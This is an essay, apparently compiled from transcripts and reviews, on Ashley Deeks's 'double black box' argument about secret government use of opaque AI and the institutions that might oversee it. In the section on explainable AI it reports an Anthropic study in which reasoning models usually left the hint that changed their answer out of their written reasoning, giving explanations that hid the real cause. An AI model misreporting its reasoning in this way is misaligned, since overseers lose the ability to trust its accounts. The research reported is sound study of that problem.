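# Ashley Deeks's interviews and podcast appearances on national-security AI

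## Ashley Deeks, her public appearances and the double black box

Ashley Deeks is an American law professor who writes on national security, intelligence and the laws of war. She uses the term "double black box" for the problem that arises when military and intelligence agencies, which already do much of their work in secret, start to rely on artificial intelligence that even its designers cannot fully explain. The AI is a black box inside the black box of government secrecy, and anyone who wants to judge what the government has done has to see through both. Deeks has made this argument on podcasts and in webinars and lectures since 2019. Oxford University Press published her book on it, *The Double Black Box*, in 2025.

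She came to the subject as a government lawyer, having spent ten years in the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser before teaching. According to the host of a UVA Law webinar, she worked there on the law of armed conflict, conventional weapons and the legal framework for the conflict with al-Qaeda. Her biography in *The Double Black Box*, the Berkman Klein Center's notice for a talk at Harvard, also lists a posting as the embassy's legal adviser in Baghdad during Iraq's constitutional negotiations. She joined the University of Virginia's law school in 2012 and is now its vice dean. In 2021 and 2022 she took leave to serve as White House associate counsel and deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. She lists government lawyers among the people who can restrain the executive, and she has held such jobs herself. However,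 in answer to a question in the webinar, she said that she was speaking in a personal capacity and not relying on anything she had done in government.

### The appearances

Four of her appearances have transcripts. The earliest is *Killer Robots and the Algorithms of War*, an episode of UVA Law's podcast "Common Law" in which the school's dean, Risa Goluboff, and vice dean, Leslie Kendrick, interviewed her about predictive algorithms in war. Play Podcasts' listing for *Common Law* gives the date as 4 June 2019. The webinar followed on 8 December 2022, according to UVA Law (2022). Her fullest spoken account of the argument is in *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast episode from Lawfare, a website on national security law. Her interviewer, Alan Rozenshtein, is a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division. The most recent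 transcript is of *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026), a panel at Brookings, a Washington think tank. The panel met while the Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic were in open dispute over the limits Anthropic sets on military use of its models.

Software produced the last three transcripts. The webinar transcript has "Sophia" for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, and the Brookings transcript once has "philanthropic" for Anthropic. Lawfare warns that its transcript may contain errors. A short quotation from any of the three may differ by a word or two from what Deeks said.

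The descriptions of her other appearances vary in usefulness. *Ashley Deeks on International Regulation of National Security AI* (Patja, Rozenshtein and Deeks, 2023) summarises her proposal that states should use the regulation of cyber operations, not nuclear arms control, as their model. *Ashley Deeks and Mark Klamberg on AI and National Security* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024) lists the topics of a four-way conversation, including whether AI companies bear legal responsibility for military use of their systems, but not her answers. The summary of an episode of "NSL Unscripted", a podcast by and for Army lawyers, gives more detail. *Government Accountability for the Use of AI with UVA Professor Ashley Deeks* (The Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School, 2024) defines the double black box and mentions several possible solutions. The notices for the events at Columbia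 (Center for Constitutional Governance, *"The Double Black Box" with Ashley Deeks*, 2025) and New York University (Reiss Center on Law and Security, 2025) describe the book, as Harvard's does, and are not evidence of what she said there. *Welcome to the Next War* (Higher Education Whisperer, 2024), a blog post by an audience member at her Australian lecture, mixes summary with objections. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) is a proper write-up of her Carnegie Mellon appearance, with direct quotations.

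| Date | Host and occasion | Theme | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2019 | "Common Law" podcast, University of Virginia | Predictive algorithms in war; "killer robots" | UVA Law, full transcript |
| 8 December 2022 | Webinar, University of Virginia | The book in progress; technology and national security law | UVA Law, machine transcript |
| 28 March 2023 | Lawfare Podcast | International rules for national security AI | Patja and colleagues, description |
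| 5 June 2024 | Lawfare Podcast, with Mark Klamberg | Regulating military AI | Frazier and colleagues, description |
| 26 June 2024 | "NSL Unscripted", Army lawyers' podcast | Holding the executive accountable for its use of AI | The Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School, description |
| July 2024 | Public lecture, Australian National University | The double black box | Higher Education Whisperer, listener's blog |
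| 8 April 2025 | Book talk, Columbia | The book | Center for Constitutional Governance, notice |
| 9 July 2025 | Lawfare Podcast | The book, chapter by chapter | Rozenshtein and colleagues, machine transcript |
| 20 October 2025 | Online talk with Beth George, New York University | The book | Reiss Center on Law and Security, notice |
| 12 November 2025 | Talk with Kristen Eichensehr, Harvard | The book | Berkman Klein Center, notice |
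| 11 March 2026 | Panel, Brookings | AI, competition with China, the Anthropic dispute | Brookings, machine transcript |
| Spring 2026 | Online lecture, Carnegie Mellon | Accountability and possible checks | Handrinos, write-up of 31 March |

### The two boxes

The outer box is government secrecy. Deeks explained to Rozenshtein and colleagues that democracies make many national security decisions in secret because the decisions draw on sensitive intelligence and technology, and a government cannot hide these from its adversaries without also hiding them from its own public. At Brookings she said that agencies classify much of this activity and generally need to. But secrecy also worries her because, as she pointed out in the UVA Law webinar, officials who work in secret do not have to test their policies in public beforehand and can conceal illegal acts or embarrassing mistakes.

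Secrecy also limits what officials inside the government can see. Rozenshtein recalled that as a government lawyer he had no idea what was going on two feet in front of him, and Deeks agreed that the box is more opaque to some officials than to others. A few "super users" can look at whatever they want because of their seniority or assignment, while everyone else learns only what they need for their own work. A Justice Department lawyer on a case about nuclear secrets will have clearance for that material, she said, but not for a counterterrorism operation on the other side of the world. The official with the best objection to a programme may therefore never hear of it.

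The inner box is the AI. Deeks did not coin "black box" in this sense, as she acknowledges. She is referring to machine-learning systems. She told the webinar audience that in these systems the data, rather than a human programmer, determine how inputs are combined to forecast an output. Her example is a program that detects lung cancer in X-rays. Programmers show it 1,000 labeled images, 500 with cancer and 500 without. The program extracts the features that mark the cancer images, even if no human can identify those features. A computer scientist then tests it on 200 new images to see how well it sorts them. Such programs now do better than human doctors, she said, although we do not always know how they reach a conclusion.

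The hospital can use the 200 test images to measure how often the program is right, but not to learn why it called one particular image cancerous. Deeks calls such a system a black box because its reasons are hidden. Rozenshtein explained that a trained system spreads what it has learned across many parameters, so an investigator cannot point to the one that "lit up" when the system took a figure in drone footage for a terrorist. Higher Education Whisperer, the blogger at her Australian lecture, thought the problem was less serious than she suggested. The blogger argued that engineers can build systems that give their reasons when asked, and that it is not that difficult to test whether an AI weapon is at least as reliable as a human operator. Deeks agrees that explanation methods help, but doubts that they will soon be good enough to settle the matter.

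Deeks is mainly concerned with what she calls high-risk national security AI, primarily tools that can kill people or lead to their detention, but also cyber tools that might start an unintended conflict. She told Rozenshtein that autonomous weapons get much of the attention in public debate, and that she wanted to think about a broader set of tools, including those for intelligence analysis and counterintelligence.

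### Public law values

Deeks says secrecy is a problem because it hides whether the government upholds what she calls public law values: legality, competence, accountability and the duty to give reasons.

Legality means that officials obey the Constitution, statutes and international law. In *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book on the Miller Center's site, Deeks writes that courts and outside litigants do less to enforce this in national security than elsewhere, so much depends on the agencies' own lawyers. Competence means that operations are well designed and efficient, and that officials do not waste public money or keep using tools that fail. Her historical example is the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. She argues that Congress would probably not have given President Johnson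 such an open-ended authorization to use force in Vietnam if more policymakers and members of Congress had known the truth.

Accountability requires that someone can trace an error to the person or agency responsible. After an American drone strike that kills civilians, classification can prevent observers from knowing even whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out. The last value requires officials to justify their decisions to others. *Secret Reason-Giving* (Deeks, 2019) describes the benefits of this practice in ordinary government, where agencies explain their rules and judges explain their rulings. Giving reasons can improve decisions, deter abuses of authority and keep officials closer to legal standards. The practice becomes difficult when officials cannot give their reasons in public.

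Her list has changed slightly since 2022, when she named legality, efficiency, accountability for mistakes, competence and fairness. By 2025 she had dropped fairness and added the duty to give reasons. The change may not mean much, since she introduced the earlier list with "things like". But fairness is the item political opponents would be most likely to disagree about, and she has said she wants to avoid that kind of disagreement.

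Rozenshtein asked her why she defends procedural values rather than substantive ones. She replied that she was trying to write a book with "some traction in reality". In a polarised country, she argued, people who disagree about what the government should do may still agree on how it should do it. Across the political spectrum, they want it to act lawfully and efficiently, and they want to be able to hold officials to account for their choices. She chose to stay out of arguments about whether the United States should build a facial recognition tool for use against a foreign group that may be terrorists or may be freedom fighters, or whether it should use AI to interfere in foreign elections. She called those fights "hard and real" and said consensus on them is further off. She accepted Rozenshtein's paraphrase that people may disagree about building Skynet, the murderous computer system in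 the *Terminator* films, and still agree that any decision to build it should go through a reasonably democratic process. Handrinos reports that she made the same case for procedure at Carnegie Mellon.

This is a prediction about politics, and in these appearances she supports it with argument rather than evidence such as votes or surveys. The four values are also less neutral than the word "procedural" suggests. Legality brings in the content of the law, including rules on whom soldiers may kill, and people who agree that an operation should be competent may disagree about how many mistaken strikes competence allows. Deeks herself goes beyond procedure to make a claim about substance. At Brookings she said that China may be willing to do things with AI that the United States should not be willing to do. She seems to think that such limits exist but that the public has to set them. At Carnegie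 Mellon she said that citizens need to signal which national security AI tools they support and which they want the government to avoid.

### From a phrase to a book

Deeks used the phrase "double black box" in print before she used it on a podcast. *Predicting Enemies* (Deeks, 2018), an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, begins with the algorithms that American judges, parole boards and police forces use to predict who will reoffend and where crime will occur. Deeks expected the military to want similar tools, because soldiers also have to decide where to patrol, whom to detain and for how long (the United States held at least 150,000 people in Afghanistan and Iraq). She urged the government not to place an "algorithmic black box" inside what many people already saw as the military's "operational black box". She wanted the military to explain how, when and why it uses such algorithms,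 and on what legal basis.

Six months later, Deeks mentioned the idea briefly on "Common Law". Kendrick had asked whether there was room for more transparency. Deeks answered that the secret programmes of the years after September 2001, such as rendition and hidden detention sites, had damaged the United States' credibility and in some cases lost it the cooperation of allies. She said the government should act early this time by being forthright about its algorithms. Without that, she said, "you end up with something I call a double black box". She now described the outer box as the whole "national security state" rather than just the military. Goluboff remarked that it sounded very scary, and the conversation moved on to who would police the military's algorithms.

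By the December 2022 webinar, "the double black box" was the working title of a book. Deeks said the book combined two lines of research that she had noticed were overlapping. One was on AI in national security. The other was on secrecy in a democracy, particularly how actors other than Congress and the courts, such as allies and technology companies, can sometimes learn what is kept secret. If citizens already worry about what officials do in secret, she asked, what happens when those officials adopt tools that neither group may be able to interpret? She had not yet written the last parts of the book, and told a questioner that she still had to think through what a statute might look like.

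Deeks's proposals came over the next two and a half years. Her 2023 paper on international rules, the subject of that March's Lawfare episode, became part of a chapter in her book. In the book she suggests, among other things, that Congress require the president to approve the riskiest uses of AI. Rozenshtein said the number of specific proposals was one of the things he liked about it. Her view of the problem also changed. In 2018 she thought the government could still avoid creating a double black box if it explained itself early. According to Handrinos, in the Carnegie Mellon lecture she treated the problem as unavoidable because officials were under pressure to use AI, and turned to the people and institutions that might keep it in check.

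## Why she says AI makes secret government harder to oversee

Deeks has complained since 2019 that public debate about military AI concentrates on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human direction. Critics call them "killer robots". In the UVA Law podcast, she told Goluboff and Kendrick that the argument over these weapons had "taken all of the oxygen out of the room". She thought militaries could use machine learning for other purposes much sooner than they could field such weapons. When Goluboff wondered whether killer robots were a decoy to keep the public worried while the government did everything else inside the double black box, Deeks said that should have been her abstract.

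### The other uses

In the podcast she added detail to the comparison with American courts and police departments in *Predicting Enemies*. The programs that judges consult on bail and sentencing compare the defendant with past offenders. Police departments use other programs to decide where to send officers on a given shift. These take into account the day of the week, the number of boarded-up houses, home football games and the phase of the moon, since a full moon makes it harder to hide a crime.

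The law of armed conflict requires a military to review periodically whether it still needs to hold each detainee, so someone has to predict how dangerous the detainee would be if released. A commander with troops in Fallujah has to decide where those troops can best prevent an attack or protect civilians.

Criticisms of criminal justice algorithms also apply to military ones. If police arrest too many Black people, an algorithm that treats arrests as a sign of danger will repeat the bias. Goluboff added that such a program judges one person by what other people have done. Deeks agreed that these criticisms were real but did not think they ruled the tools out. An algorithm that was more accurate and consistent than a human would be "worth thinking about", she said, and judges do not decide in a vacuum either. She also said the parallel with war was imperfect. A court system can often find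 out whether a released defendant was arrested again, whereas an army that releases a detainee in a war zone may never learn whether its prediction was right.

In 2019 Deeks was still predicting the detention algorithm. She had asked colleagues in the military, and academics who had served, what they thought of the idea. They found it interesting, and she inferred that no military was building such a tool yet but that one might. Militaries had already begun using machine learning to pick out items of interest in drone video, because drones record thousands of hours of footage and people tire of watching it. Her examples of such items were a man who seems to be planting a roadside bomb and a pickup truck with guns on the back.

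Deeks's list had grown by the time of a UVA Law webinar in 2022. She said intelligence agencies might use AI to work out who is connected to whom. She had also written with two colleagues about systems that, before a conflict began, would forecast an attack, where it might come from and what response would be proportionate. She worried, too, that a state could use a deepfake video of a foreign leader plotting an attack to trick an adversary into using force. By 2025 she was also talking about counterintelligence and the Department of Homeland Security.

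Some of these uses are more plausible than others. Deeks said in the webinar that machine learning works best where there is a lot of data. When a listener asked whether it could help the committee that reviews foreign investments, she said that depended on the number of deals. If there were only 20 or 30 a year, officials might as well check them by hand. Drone footage provides plenty of data. Surprise attacks are harder to forecast this way because states seldom attack one another and the circumstances differ each time.

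### How two cyber systems could start a conflict

Deeks's main worked example is a clash between autonomous cyber tools. She told Rozenshtein she chose it because her research suggested that agencies would first let AI act on its own in cyber operations, and because it shows how quickly Congress can "fall out of the picture" even though the Constitution gives it a significant role in decisions to use force. According to Handrinos, she said at Carnegie Mellon that the United States and its allies will need to answer cyberattacks faster than humans can, but that a clash between such tools could grow into a full conflict "almost accidentally".

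Deeks only outlines the argument in her talks, but *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (Deeks, 2020) sets out the steps. A military first automates its cyber defences, because people cannot keep up with the attacks. One Defense Department tool, Tutelage, was already inspecting three million packets of data a second on an unclassified network. A program that only blocks intrusions on its own side's computers raises few constitutional problems, since many constitutions let the executive repel an attack without first asking the legislature. More serious problems arise when the program can also enter someone else's network and strike back.

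An automated counterstrike may hit an uninvolved country, because attackers usually route their operations through other people's machines, and that country may respond in kind. Even if the program finds the right target, it may do more damage than anyone intended. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, gave the example of an automated counterattack that accidentally causes an airplane to crash. The other side's system may be autonomous too. Deeks quotes a United Nations report that compares the result to a stock market "flash crash", in which trading algorithms react to one another and prices collapse before a human can step in. If the damage is serious enough to count as an armed attack, the victim gains a legal right to use force in self-defence, and two states could end up fighting without either government having decided to.

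Congress would hear about this late, because Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees in writing no later than 48 hours after any "sensitive military cyber operation." The term covers offensive and defensive operations against a foreign country or terrorist group that the United States is not openly fighting, if they carry a medium or high risk of consequences such as retaliation or collateral effects. Covert action is exempt. Congress rewrote the definition in January 2021, after Deeks's article appeared, but kept the deadline.

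The 48-hour period starts with the operation, so the notice was never meant to give Congress a say beforehand. Deeks says a confrontation between two states could escalate a great deal in that time, particularly if both use autonomous systems. By the time the committees read the notice, the other side may have retaliated, and members would be voting on whether to support a conflict that had already begun. She says legislators find it very hard to refuse support by then, at least when the executive is responding to an actual attack.

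However, AI is only part of the cause of this. As Deeks explains in the same article, the executive branch already holds that it needs advance approval from Congress only for "war in a constitutional sense", and almost no cyber operation would qualify. Presidents could therefore leave Congress out before autonomous cyber tools existed. Such a tool removes the time in which a president might have consulted members anyway, or in which they might have heard about the crisis and objected.

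Some scholars also doubt that cyber operations escalate in this way. Deeks cites Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who point out that little such escalation has occurred. A state that wants to retaliate may not have the right tools, or know of a weakness in the other side's systems, when it needs them. Deeks replies that autonomy could weaken these restraints. A highly autonomous program might get into an adversary's network with less human preparation. Such a program would also make intentions harder to signal, since its operators may not know in advance what it will do or even whom it will face. A third state could also set two of its rivals' systems against each other.

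Deeks presents these only as reasons to think the danger could grow. In 2020 she wrote that fully autonomous offensive systems might still be speculative and that it was "far from clear" that the United States would launch one without meaningful human control. The example is hypothetical, and it depends more on speed than on opacity. Congress would still be too late even if engineers could explain every step the two programs took. Opacity matters afterwards, when investigators try to reconstruct the exchange and explain it in language that members of Congress can follow. They would have little outside help, because a cyber conflict has no war zone where reporters can talk to the troops.

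### The effect on the four values

In the Carnegie Mellon lecture, Deeks argued that AI makes each of her public law values harder to secure. On legality, she said that the difficulty of spotting unlawful acts in a classified setting is "going to be amplified" by the difficulty of knowing whether a particular AI tool complies with the law. Handrinos paraphrases her other three points. Outsiders already have limited information for judging whether a policy is competent, and will now also struggle to judge the quality of the AI recommendations behind it. Accountability suffers because an algorithm's error makes it harder to work out who is responsible for a bad decision. Officials who used to withhold their reasons on grounds of secrecy may now also be able to say that nobody knows what the reasons are.

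Deeks's 2020 article offers a precedent for the legality point. In 2013, the director of national intelligence declassified documents showing that the government had failed to comply with court orders on its bulk collection of telephone records. He attributed this largely to the complexity of the technology. Different parts of the National Security Agency did not share an understanding of how the system worked, so the government unintentionally misdescribed it to the surveillance court. If people inside one agency could not describe their own program accurately, Deeks argues, legislators will have trouble with highly autonomous cyber tools. The episode supports her argument, but it also shows that complexity and secrecy can cause this problem without machine learning.

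In 2019, Deeks raised another problem for competence and accountability. People tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when they suspect it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. An officer who approves every recommendation is formally responsible for the result but may have contributed very little to it. Deeks wanted the government to explain how it would train people to resist this bias.

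The claim about reasons is the most distinctive of the four. The reason for a secret decision is usually recorded somewhere, and a cleared official, a judge or a later historian may eventually read it. With an opaque AI system, there may be no such record. Even if declassified, the file would show what the system recommended and who accepted the recommendation, but not why the system chose one target over another.

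### Whether explainable AI could open the inner box

Faiza Patel (2025) wrote in her Lawfare review that the book "amply demonstrates" its thesis about opaque AI and secret programmes. Rozenshtein was also sympathetic, but asked how much of the thesis depends on AI staying opaque. He pointed out that some laboratories, particularly Anthropic, work on explainable AI, meaning methods intended to show why a system produced a given output. He asked whether the argument would still hold if they succeed reasonably well in the next few years.

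Deeks told Rozenshtein and colleagues that the inner box is an important part of the book, but that many of her concerns would remain even if that box were less opaque. The cyber example supports this, because the problem there comes from speed rather than opacity. She then gave two reasons to doubt that explanation methods will solve the opacity problem soon. First, her understanding, "not as a computer scientist", was that making a system more explainable makes it less effective, and she expected good explanations to get harder as companies pursue superintelligence. Second, a system can make up an explanation. It may make intuitive sense to a human, who still cannot tell whether it is the real reason the system "thought it was a cat instead of a dog".

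An experiment from the same year is good evidence for her worry about invented explanations. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, studied language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers, at Anthropic, gave the models multiple-choice questions and slipped hints about the answer into some of the prompts. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39%. In most cases, then, a reader would have found an argument for the answer that left out its actual cause. This also counts against the blogger at Deeks's Australian lecture, who thought engineers could build systems that give their reasons when asked. Engineers can build such systems, but the reasons they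 give may be wrong. Both models are old by now, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

Her point about performance is harder to judge, because the experiment did not measure whether a system becomes less effective as its designers make it more explainable. Any loss may well vary with the task. An agency that wants to predict which detainees are dangerous could build a simple model and a complicated one and compare their accuracy. A simple model may not be an option for a cyber tool that has to adapt to an unknown opponent.

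The Anthropic experiment also applies only partly to her examples, because it concerns models that can write down their reasoning. A network that only sorts drone images produces a label and perhaps a confidence score, but no written reasoning, so investigators must use other methods.

### Humans as black boxes

Rozenshtein answered the point about made-up explanations by saying that humans do the same. People offer false accounts of why they acted, and often they do not know that the accounts are false. He came back to this later in the interview with an imaginary official called Bob, whom a government lawyer can train as much as she likes without ever knowing what he is thinking. An AI system is at least open to more direct training, he said, and it was not obvious to him that it is more inscrutable than a person. (He went on to argue that a machine might obey the law better than Bob, which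 is a separate question.)

Deeks conceded much of this. She said it was a persistent question whether computers really are less transparent than people. In 2019 she had told Goluboff something similar, that "we all have our own algorithms inside us", which we can put into words more or less well. But Congress, she said, can summon the secretary of the treasury, ask questions, and ask more if the answers seem unreasonable, and so "triangulate" towards the truth. She said that might be harder with "a Skynet system in the witness box", though she added "maybe".

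The "maybe" is fair, because it isn't obvious that AI is harder to question than an official. An investigator can put the same case to a model a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which would be impractical with a cabinet secretary. Deeks wrote in a 2020 article that transparent algorithms might be easier to audit after the fact than human decision-makers. But the investigator would need access to a transparent algorithm, and few people outside the agency would have that access in a classified programme.

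Her answer is stronger as a point about accountability than as one about insight. A secretary knows beforehand that evasive answers can mean losing the committee's trust or the job, a risk that a model doesn't face. In practice Congress would question the official who relied on the model, and that official might truthfully say that the system had a low error rate and that nobody could explain this mistake. Further questions would reveal little more. The relevant comparison is therefore between an official who made a decision and one who approved a machine's, and Rozenshtein's objection is weaker there. Bob may misreport his reasons, but a committee can at least check them against his emails, his colleagues' accounts and what he knew at the time.

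### The assumption of narrow AI

Deeks built her argument around narrow AI, which she defined in the 2022 webinar as algorithms that try to answer a fairly specific question. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to reason, make decisions and detect causes as humans do, and she described it as closer to "the sort of terminator future". She said that people who knew far more about the technology than she did disagreed about whether AGI would take 20 years, arrive sooner or never come. Her project assumed that it would not arrive within the next decade, if ever. If it did, she said, "all bets are off" and the world would be very hard to predict.

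Rozenshtein challenged the assumption in July 2025. From what he read of the industry, he put the chance of AGI in the next few years at about 50/50, and he said even some sceptics expected something close to it within ten years. Deeks said Jack Goldsmith had asked her the same question about an earlier draft. She said she was no "super forecaster" and had not wanted to go too far in predicting a world with AGI. But she thought the double black box would probably still exist in that world, as a "more magnified problem".

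She imagined armed conflict in which humans did very little, and governments with systems that could forecast foreign events accurately or collect and analyse intelligence on a large scale. The public might quickly learn that some government had AGI, which would make the outer box slightly less dark. But it would probably not learn exactly what the systems could do, and the problems of the inner box would get worse. Congress would still lack the resources and unity to regulate the technology easily, and the agencies that controlled it would gain power over those that did not. Rozenshtein thought her analysis became more relevant as AGI got closer.

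This is a considerable change from "all bets are off", and she admitted that she had not fully thought it through. Her reason for the original assumption also makes the new position less comfortable. She saw the wish for lawful and coherent government as roughly in balance with the pressure to keep up with other countries, and thought that balance could shift if an adversary reached AGI first. The problem would then be larger just when officials were least willing to slow down and deal with it. Her remedies might still be right, but they would be harder to adopt.

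The assumption of narrow AI is outdated, whether or not any system yet counts as AGI. Commercial large language models are general-purpose systems, unlike the algorithm Deeks described in 2022, which was built to answer one fairly specific question. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon's access to these models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans.

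## Who she thinks can hold the executive to account

Deeks does not expect any single institution to see into both boxes. Congress and the courts are the usual overseers, but in the Carnegie Mellon lecture she also named the executive's own lawyers, allied governments, technology companies, and state and local authorities. In a passage that Handrinos quotes, she said of these others that "none of them is perfect," but that they can sometimes see behind the secrecy and sometimes have leverage over the executive. Her most concrete proposals are still for Congress.

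### Congress and the covert action model

Congress controls the money, passes the laws, runs investigations and can hold up a president's nominees. Deeks told Rozenshtein and colleagues that it can be pretty effective when it is "operating at full speed". Her example is the 1970s, when the Senate's Church Committee investigated the intelligence agencies' secret activities and produced a report of more than a thousand pages. She also credits the Congresses of that decade with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the War Powers Resolution (which came before the committee) and the first attempts to control covert action. She conceded that this part of the book might be less realistic than she would like. Congress acted in the 1970s only after scandals came to light. At Carnegie Mellon, she predicted more small steps unless a major crisis forces a larger one.

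In the 2022 webinar she suggested a framework statute, a law that sets who must approve, report and review a kind of government action without deciding each case. The statute could list the systems Congress accepts, the human oversight it expects and the uses it forbids, such as AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. She did not want too much detail, because changes in the technology would soon make it outdated. By 2025 she had chosen the covert action statute as a model.

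A covert action is an operation to influence conditions abroad in which the United States means to hide its role. Under section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the president must first determine that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. This "finding" must be in writing, although in an emergency the president has 48 hours to write it. It must name the agencies taking part, and it cannot authorise anything that would violate the Constitution or a statute. The president must report it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, normally before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight congressional leaders, and if he gives no advance notice he must inform the committees later and explain why. The committees cannot veto an operation, but members who dislike it can object in private or try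 to cut off its funding.

Deeks would have the president personally approve very high-risk uses of AI, on the recommendation of several national security agencies and their lawyers. The president would then notify Congress and keep it informed. The president could not later blame a mid-level official, and the lawyers would have to decide whether the use was legal before anyone used the system.

The analogy is weakest on what the president would be approving. A covert operation has a purpose and a target, whereas a system that supports battlefield command may run all day and contribute to thousands of decisions. Patel (2025) makes this criticism in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* and says Congress would need criteria for which AI-assisted decisions or incidents it should hear about. The president could approve each system rather than each use, but engineers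 keep changing these systems. The covert action statute requires presidents to report significant changes to an operation. A similar rule could cover a retrained model or a new use, although someone would have to decide which changes count as significant.

Patel also asks what members would need to see (training data, outputs, simulations) and whether they or their staff could evaluate it. Deeks shares this worry. She said in the webinar that staffers have limited time to learn these technologies, and that it is hard to get information from agencies about what is happening and what is coming next.

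Rozenshtein objected that a statute like this opens only the outer box. He imagined an official telling the intelligence committee that a system's error rate is pretty low but nobody can say why it authorised one Hellfire missile and not another. Deeks agreed that oversight would probably not reach the inner box directly, but thought it might do so indirectly. If members regularly ask why a system chose one target over another, officials have a reason to make sure beforehand that it can produce an explanation. Congress can also cut off funding. If a system had found a missile site in the mountains but its mistakes had also led to the bombing of a village, Deeks suggested, Congress could forbid its use until it reached a set level of accuracy.

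The funding threat is the better of these two answers. It requires Congress to know how often the system fails, but not why. Regular questions might only encourage agencies to buy systems that produce plausible explanations, and Deeks warns that such explanations may be invented.

The Institute for Law & AI has proposed a stronger check, requiring the executive to win Congress's approval before it deploys AI systems. It argues that legislators cannot foresee every design choice and should not rely on the executive's good faith. The requirement would give Congress a veto of the kind it lacks over covert action, but it would also demand much more of the committees whose expertise Patel and Deeks doubt.

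### Courts and government lawyers

Deeks does not put "a lot of weight on or hope in the courts". Judges have to wait for someone to bring a case, and they tend to defer to the executive on national security. She makes three exceptions, which she calls minor.

Deeks thinks judges in ordinary cases may create demand for explainable AI. If an official cannot say why an algorithm made a recommendation about someone's Social Security claim, the judge may reply that this is not good enough. She also thinks a public ruling, for instance on facial recognition, may make government lawyers wonder whether a secret programme meets the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches.

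Her remaining exception is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on applications for intelligence surveillance and so already works inside the outer box. Deeks said the judges could ask the government to "say more" if it relied on AI to show probable cause, without needing deep technical knowledge. Patel is less sure that they would demand the training data, parameters and error rates, as the book suggests, and wants Congress to require the government to disclose them. She also wants the court to examine AI when it reviews the ground rules for Section 702, a programme that targeted the communications of nearly 300,000 foreigners abroad in 2024 without individual court orders.

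Deeks expects more from the executive's own lawyers. In the webinar she said that negotiations among lawyers from different agencies sharpen the government's legal arguments and help keep it within the law. She would like agencies to consult a lawyer before they start building a system, so that the designers know what law applies and what outputs would be useful. Lawyers who arrive later are on "cleanup duty". She doubts that early consultation happens now, especially since agencies buy many of these tools from private companies.

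She also expects power to move towards the agencies that use AI most heavily. She guessed that the Defense Department and the CIA would gain power and that Treasury, Justice and State would lose it. Rozenshtein found this unintuitive because Treasury does a lot of analysis and the State Department could use AI to study foreign relations. Deeks answered that the military and intelligence agencies would be first to adopt the riskier tools, and that the Defense Department had thought harder about when to buy and use AI. She called the idea a hypothesis and said she had no direct evidence for it. If she is right, her preferred check gets weaker, because a State Department lawyer cannot argue effectively about a targeting tool that only the Pentagon understands.

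Patel would add support for other officials inside the agencies. She writes that privacy and civil liberties offices have historically lacked the access and resources they need, and that the Trump administration was making sweeping cuts to oversight staff. She proposes that Congress set minimum staffing levels and let these officials report directly to its committees.

### Allies, states, leakers and the China objection

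Allies can see some classified operations that the American public cannot. Deeks said in the webinar that allies in joint operations sometimes add their own legal restrictions to the American ones and can object when US officials behave improperly. She had found a number of historical cases. She imagines the United States and its partners in NATO, AUKUS (the pact with Australia and Britain) or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance explaining their AI systems to one another.

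States and localities run elections and often control power grids and water systems, so the federal government has reason to share intelligence with them. Deeks hesitated to call them more than "players in this space", and a state election office is unlikely to learn much about a military targeting algorithm. Leakers have no constitutional role, but they have long restrained the executive. She thinks AI makes their job harder because any newspaper reader can understand a leaked memo but not a leaked algorithm. But readers could still understand a leaked memo about an algorithm's failures.

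Rozenshtein doubted that any of this would survive competition with China. Opposition to China sometimes seemed to him the only bipartisan consensus left in Washington, and he could not see Congress slowing military AI over an occasional mistaken strike on a village. "You might well be right," Deeks replied. In a passage on the Miller Center site, she and Kristen Eichensehr, a fellow law professor at Virginia, warn that when such a consensus removes the usual arguments, the loss of these checks can encourage groupthink and lead the government into actions that start or escalate conflicts.

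She offered two reasons for some hope. Allies are outside the Washington consensus and may be more cautious, partly for legal reasons, and the United States may hesitate if it risks losing their cooperation. She also thought systems that comply with public law values might have a commercial advantage, an argument she attributed to former officials Michèle Flournoy and Avril Haines. American soldiers would be comfortable using such systems, and foreign governments might prefer them to less tested Chinese ones. She wondered whether this was "too Pollyannaish".

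The point about allies is the stronger one, at least where the United States needs something from them, but an ally equally afraid of China may not object. The commercial argument covers only part of what Deeks wants, because a foreign buyer has good reason to care whether a weapon works but little reason to care whether Congress knew about it. When a listener raised China in the webinar, Deeks said that Americans should set their limits by their own values, whatever an adversary does, but Rozenshtein's question was whether they will.

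### Companies: Project Maven and Anthropic

Deeks told the webinar audience that companies can check the government. Firms such as Microsoft and Google collect information about cyber threats that would count as intelligence if an agency gathered it, so they can judge whether the government's analysis is right. Companies can also refuse to sell to the government. She gave the example of Google, which chose not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to interpret drone and satellite footage. As she understood it, Google made that choice because it worried that its tools would contribute to targeted killings that it considered contrary to international law.

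The Pentagon continued Maven without Google's technology after the company withdrew. Military leaders have since credited the programme with greatly reducing the time needed to find and strike targets, according to the Brennan Center.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a harder test. According to *The Pentagon Designates Anthropic as a Supply Chain Risk* (Wittes and Rozenshtein, 2026), the company's 2025 contract barred using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous military operations. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would accept only AI contracts that allowed all lawful uses.

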